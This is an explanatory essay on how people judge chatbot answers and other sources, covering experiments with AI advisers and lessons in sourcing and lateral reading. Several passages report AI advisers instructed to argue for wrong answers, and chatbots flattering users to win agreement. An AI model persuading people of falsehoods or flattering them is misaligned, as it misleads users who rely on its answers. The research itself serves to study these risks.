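Earlier studies found that people could judge an adviser without feedback. In one, participants guessed the dates of historical events and then saw another person's estimate. Anyone with a rough idea of the period can tell immediately that an adviser who dates the American Constitution to 1450 doesn't know the answer. People don't get this clue when the adviser chooses between two answers, and an adviser who can explain an answer may make even a poor one sound plausible.

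What people already know also matters. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which an AI adviser's record could not explain the result. True claims had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over false ones when someone was 90 per cent confident in her answer, but about one point when she was 50 per cent confident. People often ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, where this protection is weakest. Confidence also wasn't a dependable guide, since 45 per cent of answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

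Students who worked out that an adviser was unreliable still couldn't tell why. In the first experiment, students whose adviser was always wrong rated the explanation that it was making mistakes (5.7 out of 7) almost as highly as the explanation that somebody had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). Four errors in a row were unlikely to come from guessing, but a tool with bad information can also be consistently wrong, and the students couldn't rule that out.

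These experiments exaggerate some of the danger. No ordinary chatbot is wrong every time, the researchers chose questions that people find hard, and the students earned nothing for correct answers. Each student had only five short conversations in one sitting, so the results don't show what months of use would teach. Every adviser was also instructed to argue for an answer somebody else had chosen, whereas most chatbot errors are accidental. GPT-4.5 sometimes stopped defending the wrong answer. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and students had to work out when it would be half as big as on day 10. GPT-4.5 was supposed to argue for day 5 instead of the correct answer, day 9, but stopped doing so in 54 per cent of those conversations.

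### Checking a chatbot with a search engine

The students in those experiments were not allowed to look anything up, but Ruth can. Yazan and his co-authors tested how much looking things up helps. They gave 199 people six questions, each with four options and a chatbot's answer beside it. The chatbot's answer was right for three of them. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for a web search or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

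One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat in India, but the chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a kind of animal and not a single one. Careful readers could have noticed that error from the question and answer alone. For most of the other questions, they had to check other sources.

Most participants checked the chatbot's answers either every time or never. Of the 199, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots in general checked less, and people checked more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Whether the answer was wrong made no detectable difference to how much they checked. Checking was therefore poorly targeted, and people who always checked spent as much effort on right answers as on wrong ones.

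Participants relied on the chatbot too much or too little even when they could check its answers. Those with more trust in chatbots were more often right when the chatbot was right and more often wrong when it was wrong. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot showed the opposite pattern, so some of them rejected correct answers. These patterns fit a difference in response bias. Participants who knew more about AI and chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, with no detectable drop in accuracy when it was right, which looks more like discernment.

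Consulting other AI tools was associated with higher accuracy, but visiting more ordinary websites was not. This doesn't show that a second chatbot is a better check than a search, because participants chose their own sources and the researchers deliberately picked questions on which websites conflict. The researchers also took the wrong options from misleading search results, so someone who searched quickly could easily find support for one of them.

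Half of the participants talked to a chatbot with a warmer style, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the answer was wrong, the odds that participants agreed with the warm chatbot were about twice as high as with the neutral one. Yazan and his co-authors conclude that warmth increases over-reliance, but the estimated effect for correct answers was nearly as large, although it just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may make people more likely to agree with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong, which would also reduce under-reliance.

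### When fluent prose stops being evidence

People tend to treat fluent, well-organised speech as a sign of knowledge. This usually works with other people, since few can talk fluently about cardiology without having studied it. Maynard (2026) argues in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that fluency is not a reliable sign of knowledge in language models. A model produces polished sentences whether or not their content is true, and without the hesitation that might warn a listener that a person doesn't know the subject.

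Maynard says the same of helpfulness and apparent disinterest. If a neighbour spends an hour on Ruth's question, he shows that he cares about her, because he could have spent the hour on something else. A chatbot gives up almost nothing by being patient with everyone. It also seems impartial, but only because it has no interests, and having no interests doesn't make its answers accurate. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals". The chatbot isn't faking its fluency and patience, but Ruth can't learn from them what she would learn from the same qualities in a person.

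Maynard argues that people will find a chatbot's fluent prose harder to discount than advertising, though both are easy to produce. People know that any company can call its product the best, and that it wants to sell it. A chatbot's answer looks as if it took effort, responds to the reader's own question and has no obvious motive behind it. He accepts that people may still learn to discount fluent prose, as they did advertising, if they can find another cue that goes with accuracy. *Beyond checking*, a paper on university students, also warns that AI can produce fluency and apparent expertise without the knowledge behind them.

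Maynard acknowledges that nobody has yet tested his hypothesis directly, but the experiments by Jones and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. In the third experiment, half of the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line message giving the adviser's answer. On the fifth question, 17 per cent of them switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42 per cent of those who had a conversation. The conversation contained both reasons and fluent prose, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Conversation also had a benefit on the earlier questions, where students without feedback resisted false answers more than true ones if they discussed them, but not if they saw only the one-line message.

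Flattery may be part of the explanation. When an AI adviser disagreed with someone, its odds of persuading them were about two and a half times as high if its first message flattered them. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so they can't say it caused the switch. Maynard thinks training encourages flattery. Developers adjust models to give answers that people rate highly, and he cites a 2024 study by Sharma and others in which raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. Models differ in how often they flatter people. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 did so in 40 per cent of conversations and GPT-5 in 8 per cent.

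Studies of web pages suggest that children also rely on how a text looks. Einav, Levey and colleagues (2020), in *Epistemic vigilance online*, showed pairs of pages to 48 children aged eight to ten to test whether inaccuracies affected which page they trusted. *Trust issues*, by Brown and Gummerum, reports that children have been found to mistrust pages with typing errors but not pages with errors of meaning. Chatbots rarely make spelling mistakes, so a child who judges by spelling may trust a chatbot's answer even when it is wrong.

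Maynard also speculates that clever, well-educated users could be more vulnerable, because they use AI more, feel sure they would notice a problem and are good at finding reasons for what they already believe. The evidence so far suggests the opposite. In Jones and colleagues' first three experiments, people who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade, and in Yazan and colleagues' study, people who knew more about chatbots did better against wrong answers. But students who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting an adviser on those subjects. Subject knowledge may protect people less than Maynard expects, though these students were rating their own knowledge.

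Researchers could test Maynard's claim directly by giving people the same right and wrong answers both in polished prose and in prose with hedges and hesitations. If Maynard is correct, people should accept more of the right answers and more of the wrong ones when the prose is polished. It would be more useful to find a style that led people to accept fewer wrong answers without accepting fewer right ones, and this would require a tool that hedges when it is likely to be mistaken.

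### People and machines as rival sources

Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. They recruited American adults online and paired some of them, and one person in each pair had to persuade the other of an assigned answer. Others talked to GPT-5. Everyone who received advice saw the correct answer after each question. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI adviser 83 per cent of the time and with the human adviser 65 per cent of the time.

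The AI was already more persuasive in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a record. When it disagreed with people, they switched to its answer 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for human advisers. People therefore relied heavily on the AI at first, and less when they saw it make errors. A human adviser's record mattered much less. On the last question, people switched to the human adviser's answer 51 per cent of the time if the adviser had always been right and 45 per cent if the adviser had been right half the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. But these advisers were ordinary people arguing for answers they had not chosen and often did not understand. Their explanations may have offset the trust they gained by being right.

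People trust recognised human experts more than AI systems. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (July 2025), Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg asked 1,502 American adults to read conversations in which a patient sought advice about, for example, chest discomfort. The advice was the same whether the adviser was a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data or ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot.

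| Source | Credibility of the advice (1–5) | Competence (1–7) | Benevolence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed nurse | 3.53 | 5.60 | 5.39 |
| "AI nurse" | 3.13 | 4.82 | 4.76 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 4.88 | 4.81 |

Participants preferred the nurse but rated all three sources above the midpoint for competence and benevolence. They were willing to rate a program's benevolence, which the questionnaire described with words such as "trustworthy" and "unbiased". Calling the AI a nurse and mentioning its medical training made no significant difference.

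The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Participants rated the credibility of advice that matched common expectations at 3.46 on average, and surprising advice at 3.12. The surprising advice was also accurate, so they rated correct information lower because it was unexpected. The gap was larger for chest discomfort than for diet. None of the advice was meant to be false, so the study shows which sources people favour but not how well they tell good advice from bad. The researchers also excluded anyone who couldn't say who the adviser was, so the results may overstate how much the source label matters to less attentive readers.

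People who were sceptical of doctors rated the AI nurse as slightly more competent (a correlation of 0.18). *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) proposes that distrust of people can lead someone to trust AI instead. Landrum and colleagues' results support this only in part, since people who were sceptical of doctors did not rate ChatGPT more highly. If Ruth had lost faith in her doctor, she might turn to a chatbot without any evidence that it was more accurate.

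The subject of a question also affects which source people prefer. In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) asked 102 Colombian students whether they would rather consult an AI or a person in each of 30 imaginary situations. The students tended to choose AI for factual questions and people for social ones. The researchers used response times to model any initial leaning separately from how quickly a choice built up. They found almost no initial leaning, so the students seem to have been responding to the situation rather than to a fixed preference. However, the students saw no answers from either source, and they may have had good or bad reasons for thinking that AI was better with facts.

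### Children choosing between people and machines

The evidence on how children choose between people and machines is less settled. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas summarise research in which children could prefer an accurate robot to an inaccurate person but often favoured people by default. Three- and four-year-olds also forgave people's errors more readily than machines' errors. Young children may therefore adjust their trust more in response to a machine's record than to a person's, as adults did in Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment.

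The risk seems to change with age. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas review research in which machines' human-like features had more influence on younger children, while older children tended to trust machines too much as sources of information. For example, a five-year-old might believe a robot because it has a friendly face, while a ten-year-old might believe a chatbot because she thinks computers know everything. A lesson teaching only that robots aren't people would do little to help the ten-year-old.

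In a typical experiment with these robots, the machine misnames a ball or a cup, and the child can see the mistake. A ten-year-old who asks a chatbot about volcanoes usually can't tell if the answer is wrong. The robot studies show what children do with errors they notice, but provide little evidence about whether children notice a chatbot's errors.

### How much tools differ

People who have learned how far to trust one chatbot may be badly wrong about another. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, even two models from the same company differed. When they had to defend false answers to the same questions, GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6 per cent of conversations and GPT-5 never did. Someone used to the older model might have taken the newer one's persistence as a sign that it was right.

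Tools could also differ in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. A tool that guesses less isn't always more accurate, because accuracy also depends on how many questions it can answer correctly. Suppose one model can answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the other 20. It gives 90 answers, and 89 per cent of them are right. A second model can answer only 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on a tenth of the other 60. It gives 46 answers, and 87 per cent of them are right.

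When the second model doesn't have the answer, it usually indicates this, so its user knows to look elsewhere. The first gives a wrong answer half the time, in the same confident prose as its right ones. A person who switched from the second to the first might still expect a warning when the chatbot doesn't have the answer. Even a test score for the model she is using would be only a rough guide, because a question like Ruth's about a little-known herbal extract may be harder than the average test question.

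## Teaching readers to notice who is speaking

Readers can identify the person or organisation behind most articles, letters and web pages, but this is often harder with a chatbot's answer. Sourcing means noticing who produced a document, when and why, and using this to judge its content. Many readers do it only when asked. In the chocolate milk experiment, about four in ten participants could not say afterwards what the commentator's job was. Lessons in sourcing are meant to change this, and many draw on how historians read.

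### How historians and students read the same documents

Wineburg (1991), in *On the Reading of Historical Texts*, compared how eight historians and eight able American high school students read the same eight documents about the Battle of Lexington, the first fighting of the American Revolutionary War. He asked them to say their thoughts aloud as they read. The documents contradicted one another and included eyewitness accounts, a school textbook passage and an extract from a novel.

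The historians checked who had written a document before reading it 98 per cent of the time, and the students did so 31 per cent of the time. Most students started at the first word, reached the author's name last, and treated it as one more piece of information.

Knowing more about the period doesn't explain the difference. In an article for the American Historical Association (1992), Wineburg reported that four of the historians specialised in other subjects, such as Asian history or French art, and averaged only 35 per cent on a quiz about American history. Two of the students outscored one of the historians. Yet the historians agreed far more closely about which documents to trust, with an average correlation of 0.65 between their rankings, compared with 0.14 for the students.

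All eight historians ranked a British officer's diary first or second. He admitted losing control of his troops, which he had little reason to invent. No student ranked the diary that high. The textbook described farmers bravely standing their ground, which contradicted witnesses on both sides, so the historians ranked it last, below the novel. Three students ranked the textbook at or near the top, and one called it "straight information". Although trusting a textbook is usually sensible, these students kept trusting this one after reading eyewitnesses who contradicted it.

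History teachers now teach three habits that come from this comparison. Besides sourcing, pupils learn corroboration, which means comparing documents to see where they agree and conflict, and contextualisation, which means placing a document in the time and circumstances of its writing. For example, one historian read a letter that a Massachusetts leader had sent to London after the battle, and took its mention of the "sister colonies" as an appeal to other Americans, who needed persuading to unite. The Digital Inquiry Group, which publishes history lessons, has pupils practise all three habits on the question of who fired first at Lexington.

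The study was small, and historians who agree with one another may still be wrong. They can also read too much into an author. When the president of Yale College called the colonists "peasants" in his diary, two historians took him for a snob. Wineburg points out that in 1775 the word could be an insult or simply mean people who worked the land. Pupils who guess at an author's motives should therefore say that they are guessing and look for other evidence.

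### Remembering who said what

The documents model, developed by the psychologists Anne Britt, Charles Perfetti and Jean-François Rouet, describes what a skilled reader stores in memory. Brante and Strømsø explain in *Sourcing in text comprehension* how it extends an older theory about reading a single text. In the older theory, a reader stores the literal meaning of the text and uses what she already knows to build a picture of the situation the text describes. The documents model adds that someone reading several documents also has to combine them into one picture and remember which source made which claim and how the sources relate to each other.

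Suppose Ruth reads the post about the capsules, the leaflet in her tablet box and a page from a health agency. If she remembers only what they say, she is left with conflicting statements about herbal extracts. If she also remembers the sources, she knows that the seller made one claim and that the agency disputes it. She can then discount the seller's claim if she learns a week later that he has no medical licence, whereas otherwise she wouldn't know which of her beliefs to doubt.

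Both outcomes occurred in Wineburg's study. One student realised that he couldn't rely on the details in Howard Fast's novel, but by the last document he had absorbed some of them into his account of the battle. A historian also remembered the novel's description of how the colonists had lined up, but not where he had read it. He turned back to check, laughed and said, "Oh, that's from Fast! Forget it!" He had remembered the source no better than the student, but he expected every detail to have one and went to look for it.

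Keeping this record takes effort, so readers tend to do it only when they need to, for instance to write an argument or to make sense of documents that contradict each other. Most sourcing lessons therefore use conflicting documents, which give pupils a reason to ask who wrote them.

### A page of reasons to be vigilant

Pupils may know how to judge a source but not use that knowledge. In *Watch out!* (2015), Stadtler, Paul and colleagues tested whether a short written text could prompt them to do so. They asked 112 pupils, with an average age of nearly 15, at a German academic secondary school to find out whether the artificial sweetener aspartame is harmful. The pupils had ten minutes to read six short web articles, three on each side. To learn who was behind an article, they had to click on a link to a separate page.

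Half of the pupils, chosen at random, also got a 221-word text with their instructions. In it, the researchers explained that knowledge is unevenly spread, that hardly anyone checks what people publish online, and that readers therefore depend on authors to be competent and mean well. They advised pupils to ask on every site whether the author knew enough about the topic. Afterwards, all the pupils wrote an essay giving their own view, then tried to match six claims to the sources they came from.

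| Average per pupil | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to pages about the author | 0.71 | 3.30 |
| Seconds spent on those pages | 7 | 51 |
| Seconds spent on the articles | 441 | 412 |
| References to a source in the essay | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Comments on a source's quality | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| Claims matched to the right source (of 6) | 1.89 | 2.66 |

Pupils who had read the text were also more likely to conclude that aspartame is not harmful. The researchers had designed the sources to favour this answer. For example, a spokesman for the European Food Safety Authority defended the sweetener, and a farmer who sold aspartame-free drinks attacked it. This result matters more than the extra clicks, because pupils who had only become suspicious of all six sources would have had no reason to side with the food authority.

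The text contained no instructions for rating an author's expertise or motives, so the pupils must already have been able to do some of this. In an earlier study by Stadtler and others, ninth-graders (14 to 15 years old) also judged sources well when asked, but they rarely did so unprompted.

It is less clear why the text worked. It gave pupils reasons for checking sources and also told them to check, so they may just have done as they were told. Stadtler and colleagues reply that simple requests to pay attention to sources had little effect in earlier studies, but they accept that only a trial with a third group, given the request without the reasons, could settle this. The gains were also modest in absolute terms. Even with the text, pupils matched fewer than half of the claims to the right source, and many of their essays can't have mentioned any source.

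### When both speakers are experts

Looking up an author doesn't help much if pupils assume that anyone with a title is an expert on everything. In *Improving vocational students' consideration of source information when deciding about science controversies*, Stadtler, Scharrer and colleagues (2016) taught students at vocational schools that experts specialise because societies divide cognitive labour. In at most two lessons, the students discussed how to judge whether a person's expertise fits the question. The researchers tested them before and after the training and compared them with a group that had not yet had it.

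Trained students became more inclined to agree with an expert in the relevant field than with one in a less relevant field. They also referred to the source more often when justifying a decision. But they did not get better at remembering which source had made which claim.

A teacher could run a lesson on the same idea with two invented texts by honest writers who sell nothing. Both texts discuss whether someone who takes tablets for high blood pressure can safely add the capsules that Ruth saw. Professor Hall, a botanist who has studied the plant for 20 years, writes that villagers have drunk it as tea for centuries and that it is safe with any medicine. Dr Osei, a clinical pharmacologist who studies how drugs act in patients, writes that the extract may strengthen the effect of the tablets and could make some patients faint.

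Pupils first write down each claim with the speaker's name beside it. Before choosing a side, they work out what somebody would have to know to answer the question, which in this case is how the extract and the tablets act together in the body. Then they decide whose training covers this and justify their choice in two or three sentences. A good answer would be: "I believe Dr Osei, because the question is about mixing two substances in a patient, which is what she studies. Professor Hall knows the plant, but he doesn't mention any research on people who take the tablets."

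A pupil who writes "I believe Hall because he is a professor" has treated a title as expertise. The teacher can show her the problem by keeping the same two speakers and asking instead whether the capsules contain the plant named on the label. Hall is the better source on that question, so pupils who have learned only to trust doctors over professors will get it wrong.

Another pupil may prefer Hall because he writes clearly and sounds sure, while Osei keeps writing "may" and "could". To find out which pupils are judging by style, the teacher should make the botanist's text the more polished one. In the next pair of texts, the relevant expert should be the better writer, because otherwise pupils may learn to treat clumsy prose as a sign of truth.

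The third common failure is forgetting who made a claim, which shows up only later. If the teacher reads out the claims a week afterwards and asks who made each one, some pupils will remember the claim that the plant is "safe with any medicine" but not that a botanist made it. The 2016 training improved decisions without improving this kind of memory. A pupil can decide well without it while she has the texts in front of her, but she needs it once the texts are gone and she remembers the claim only as something she heard somewhere.

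Writing down the source of each claim may help readers remember who said what. Brante and Strømsø describe a one-lesson trial by Yvonne Kammerer and others in which lower secondary pupils filled in worksheets that linked sources to content. On average, these pupils scored 2.26 standard deviations (g) higher than an untrained group at remembering sources, and 1.20 higher at linking sources to the right content.

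Even the right specialism is only a rough guide, since specialists make mistakes and disagree with each other. Allard and Clavien (2024), in *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication*, make a similar point about signs of prestige, such as an article's citation count. They think these signs help an outsider who has little time and nobody to ask, but the signs can undervalue researchers who publish in languages other than English, and they don't rule out fraud. A pupil who sides with Dr Osei should be ready to change her mind if other pharmacologists disagree.

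### Learning from other pupils' strategies

Pupils can also learn by comparing a good way of choosing sources with a bad one. Jason Braasch and his colleagues tested this kind of lesson, known as contrasting cases, with upper secondary students in 2013. The students read descriptions of how other students had used a set of documents. They worked out individually which strategies were good, then discussed them in groups and as a class.

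A teacher using this method might describe two invented pupils, Anna and Ben, who are writing about whether energy drinks harm teenagers. Ben picks the page with the most facts and the best pictures. Anna picks a shorter page because a heart specialist wrote it, and leaves out a longer one because a drinks company published it. The class has to explain why Anna's choices are better and decide whether she made any mistakes. Perhaps she should have read the company's page too, since it could cite studies that she can find elsewhere.

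In Braasch's trial, the researchers asked students to rank documents by usefulness and justify their rankings. The students also wrote essays, which the researchers scored for scientific ideas to see whether students had drawn on the relevant documents. Trained students judged sources better and knew more about the topic than the comparison group. However, the comparison group had ordinary lessons, so the trial can't show whether comparing cases works better than explaining what to look for.

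Another simple method is to hide the source at first. In a lesson plan in Literacy Now (2018), Eva Wennås Brante and Carita Kiili suggest copying a blog post about aspartame onto a slide without names or logos. Pupils read it and discuss the content. Then they learn that the publisher has a financial interest in people believing aspartame is safe, and discuss how this changes their reading.

According to the plan, the exercise is not meant to show whether the post is true or false. A teacher should stress this, since pupils could easily conclude that aspartame must be dangerous because the company denies it. In the materials for the 2015 trial, the food authority's spokesman also defended aspartame but did not share the company's motive. A class that does this exercise several times should also find some trustworthy publishers.

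### Younger pupils

Preschool children can pick the better of two informants when they can watch both speak, but older children often fail to do the same with a text. In *Teaching Fourth and Fifth Graders to Evaluate Information Sources During Text Comprehension*, Macedo-Rouet, Braasch and colleagues (2013) gave pupils aged about nine to eleven short texts in which two people argued about an issue. Most pupils could identify who had said what, but they did not consider each person's characteristics when judging how much that person knew about the issue.

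The researchers then tried a single lesson in which an adult showed pupils how to think about the two people and discussed it with them. According to Brante and Strømsø, only the weaker readers got better at recognising which person had the expertise. The stronger readers may have had less room to improve.

At this age, a teacher can therefore spend less time on who is speaking and more on what that speaker could know. If a cyclist and a doctor disagree about whether helmets prevent head injuries, pupils could list what each is likely to know from experience. The cyclist knows how a helmet feels on a long ride, and the doctor knows which injuries bring people to the hospital. A short text with two speakers suits this age because it needs little reading, though Brante and Strømsø think separate documents give pupils more information about sources.

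### Sources inside other sources

Web pages often quote people, so a reader may have to judge both the publisher and the person quoted. In *The effect of document source trustworthiness on the evaluation and strategic use*, Londra and Saux studied how readers combine the two judgments.

Psychology students at a South American university read two short texts about cystic fibrosis, a rare genetic disease. Each text quoted a different person recommending a different treatment. Students in a pilot test had rated both people as moderately trustworthy. One text appeared in the proceedings of a scientific meeting and the other in the magazine of a pseudoscientific society. After reading both, the psychology students wrote an essay on which treatment was better.

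In the first experiment, 27 students did this without training. In the second, 104 students first had a 25-minute session by video call, adapted from a lesson that Pérez Muñoz, Potocki and colleagues (2018) designed for ninth-graders. The students learned to ask who is making a claim and why, and where it appears, and then discussed examples in groups of about 30.

| | Without training | With training |
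|---|---|---|
| Trust in the scientific meeting (0–10) | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Trust in the pseudoscientific magazine (0–10) | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Trust in the person quoted by the meeting (0–10) | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Trust in the person quoted by the magazine (0–10) | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Chose the treatment from the meeting | 52% | 63% |

The trained students trusted the good publication slightly more and the bad one much less, as they should if their discernment had improved. But the researchers did not assign students to the two experiments at random. The first took place in a computer room and the second online during the pandemic, with older students. The difference between 52 and 63 per cent could also easily be due to chance, because so few students took part in the first experiment. And the researchers told the trained students to keep the session in mind, so the results don't show what the students would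 have done without a reminder.

Trained students also trusted a person less if the magazine had quoted him. This is often reasonable, because a careful publisher chooses whom to quote. But a dishonest publisher can quote a real expert to look respectable, and a reader who trusts the expert less as a result may reject a true claim. The session didn't cover how to weigh a publisher against the person it quotes. A teacher could add an example of a reliable scientist quoted on an unreliable site, and ask pupils what they would need to know before believing the quotation.

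### Whether pupils use it when nobody asks

Brante and Strømsø reviewed 18 trials of sourcing lessons, from primary school to university. In 14, the final test used a new task, which is some evidence that pupils could apply what they had learned beyond the examples in the lesson. In many of these tests, though, pupils had to rate or rank sources, which prompted them to pay attention to the sources.

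Tasks that don't mention sources give mixed results. In a trial by Jennifer Wiley and others, university students learned how to judge reliability, ranked some documents and then saw how experts had ranked them. When they later researched volcanic eruptions, they returned to the reliable websites more often than untrained students did (g = 1.03) and explained eruptions more accurately in their essays (g = 1.00). Kim and Hannafin studied a biology course in which students who used a program for recording and evaluating sources did better than the comparison group during the course, but no better on a new task afterwards. The comparison group had a checklist for evaluating sources, so the program may have added little beyond that.

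Pupils can also get better at explaining their ratings of websites without rating them more accurately. In a trial by Zhang and Duke, trained primary school pupils gave better reasons for their ratings than untrained pupils did and ranked a set of sites more accurately, but their ratings of single sites were no more accurate. A teacher who marks only the reasons could miss that the ratings haven't improved.

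An advantage of history lessons is that pupils use sources for a purpose other than passing a test on them. Reisman, in *The "Document Based Lesson"*, quotes a pupil who had got through textbook lessons by finding the answer near each question and copying it: "So you didn't have to read." In Reisman's lessons, pupils used conflicting documents to answer questions such as why a steelworkers' strike in 1892 turned violent. Brante and Strømsø report that Reisman's pupils also improved on a standardised reading test not written to match the lessons (g = 0.32). The lessons covered much more than sourcing, so it is hard to say how much of this gain came from it.

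None of the 18 trials tested pupils more than about a week after the lessons. Some of the gains may well fade, because pupils don't always see the point of sourcing at school. In interviews that Brante and Strømsø describe, ninth-graders knew how to judge sources but seldom did so for schoolwork, partly because their teachers didn't encourage it. A lesson by a visiting researcher won't change that if the regular teacher goes back to accepting essays without sources.

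When Walraven and others asked regular teachers to build sourcing into history lessons, the teachers delivered only part of the programme and some pupils were not motivated. Still, six of the eight teacher-led trials had significant effects. A school could make the habit of checking sources more likely to last by having teachers of several subjects ask "Who says so, and how would they know?" about ordinary homework. Some months later, a biology teacher could test whether the habit has lasted by slipping an unreliable source into the readings for an essay.

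## Teaching readers to check a source by looking elsewhere

In most sourcing lessons, pupils can trust the name at the top of a document. But on the web, the people behind a page write their own description and can leave out anything that counts against them. Lateral reading gets around this by having the reader leave the page and find out what other sources say about whoever is behind it. The term comes from the row of new tabs the reader opens across the top of the browser.

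### How fact-checkers read an unfamiliar site

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017; journal version 2019) watched ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year students at Stanford University judge live websites. The participants thought aloud as they worked and could go anywhere on the internet.

In one task, they compared articles about bullying from two American organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics, with 64,000 members, is the world's largest professional body for children's doctors. The American College of Pediatricians has perhaps 200 to 500 members. It split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Francis Collins, a former director of the National Institutes of Health, has complained that the College quoted his book out of context.

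In another task, they judged an article on minimumwage.com, which argued that higher wages would raise food prices and eliminate jobs. The site is a project of the Employment Policies Institute, which calls itself a non-profit research organisation. Visitors to this site or the institute's own would not learn that both are the work of Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels.

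| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment of the College (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Judgment of the Academy (0–2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Time before leaving the College's first page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Found the firm behind minimumwage.com | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Time taken to find it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

The times are averages for those who left the page or found the firm. Two historians and nine students never left the College's first page. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable, while half of the historians would not commit themselves and 15 of the 25 students chose the College. The scores for the Academy show that the fact-checkers were not just suspicious of everything, since someone who distrusted both organisations would have lost points.

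The fact-checkers were not always the fastest. On a task to find out who had paid for a court case about teachers' job security, the students took 1 minute 42 seconds on average and the fact-checkers 2 minutes 8 seconds, but the fact-checkers scored 3.6 out of 4 for the quality of their answers and the students 2.3. One student took the name from a campaign site run by a teachers' union without commenting on who ran it. One fact-checker added "court records" to her search and read the list of results for nearly 20 seconds before opening any of them. Wineburg and McGrew call this habit of reading the results first "click restraint".

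The study was small, and the researchers chose the sites. The fact-checkers also already knew a lot about news outlets and campaign groups, so the study can't separate the effect of their method from that of their knowledge. Still, two of the historians worked much as the fact-checkers did and judged the sites far better than their colleagues.

### Why careful reading of the page misleads

Historians are good at working out who wrote an old letter and why, but that skill did not help most of these historians online. Seven of the ten looked at the references under the College's article and took the well-known journals there as a good sign, although anyone can cite a real journal. Students liked the College's logo, its clear headings and the lack of advertisements. One student thought that an address ending in .org might mean government funding, but anyone who pays a fee can register such an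 address, as Andrews (2022) explains in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*.

A feature of a page is useful evidence of honesty only if dishonest sources find it hard to copy. Suppose that 95 per cent of honest medical organisations put references under their articles, and 90 per cent of front groups (organisations that hide whose interests they serve) do the same. A reader who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a site is honest should then raise her estimate to only about 51 per cent when she sees references.

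Now suppose that journalists have exposed 60 per cent of front groups and have wrongly accused 5 per cent of honest organisations. If the reader searches and finds an accusation against the site, the chance that it is honest falls from 50 to 8 per cent. If she finds none, the chance rises to 70 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a reader can learn more from a minute of searching than from ten minutes of close reading, and why a search can justify trust as well as doubt.

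Education Week (2023) gives the example of the International Life Sciences Institute, which presents itself as a non-profit organisation that provides science to improve health. Large food companies fund it. Even a careful reader of its website will not learn that the chocolate maker Mars left the institute because it did not want to take part in "advocacy-led studies", or that Coca-Cola left in 2021.

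Many schools and libraries nevertheless give pupils a checklist to apply to the page. The best known is the CRAAP test (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose). Some lists have as many as 30 questions. Minimumwage.com would do well on many of them, since it links to respected newspapers, has an "About" page and belongs to a registered charity. Pupils also invent bad checks, such as looking for a copyright symbol, which 12- and 13-year-olds did in research mentioned by Brown and Gummerum.

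Wineburg and McGrew suspect that checklists make pupils easier to fool, but they did not compare checklists with any other method. The checklist questions about authority and purpose are good, but pupils tend to answer them from the page itself. A school attached to its checklist could keep those two questions and require pupils to find the answers elsewhere.

### What to do, in order

1. Stop before reading closely, and find the name of the organisation or person behind the page.
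2. Open new tabs, so that the original page stays available.
3. Search for the organisation, not the topic. Put its name in quotation marks and add a word such as "funding".
4. Read down the list of results before clicking. The address and the short extract under each result often show who wrote it.
5. Choose sources that don't depend on the organisation, such as a newspaper investigation, an encyclopedia article with references or a professional register.
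6. Decide whether the original page deserves more time.

One of the fact-checkers, whom Wineburg and McGrew call Checker A, followed roughly this order when checking minimumwage.com. She looked at the article for six seconds, then clicked on "About", where she found the name of the Employment Policies Institute. She opened the institute's site in a new tab, read its description of itself and called it "profoundly not helpful". After just over half a minute, she searched for the institute's name.

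Checker A skipped the first four results and opened an entry on SourceWatch, a site about lobbying and public relations. According to the entry, the institute was one of several front groups that a public relations firm had created. The entry also quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute's address and seen no sign of an office. To check these claims, she followed the entry's reference to a National Public Radio story and searched that page for the institute's name. She knew who was behind the site a little over two minutes after she started.

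One of the historians also tried to look elsewhere but did not know how to search. She typed "minimum wage.com" with a space in the middle and no quotation marks, and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She added the word "conservative?" and got similar results. Then she gave up and went back to judge the site by its research page. Pupils therefore need practice in searching as well as advice to search.

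A pupil might conclude about minimumwage.com: "A firm that works for restaurants and hotels runs this site, and those businesses would have to pay more if the minimum wage went up. I would use it to find out what employers argue, but I would get the figures from somewhere else." This is better than "The site is fake", because knowing who paid for an argument doesn't show that it is wrong.

Mike Caulfield, an American writer on digital literacy, put similar advice into an easier-to-remember method called SIFT, which stands for stop, investigate the source, find better coverage and trace claims to their original context. *Moving Beyond Willpower* (Goodsett, 2026) describes lateral reading as a key part of SIFT. The last two steps are useful when the source hardly matters, as when a friend passes on a rumour.

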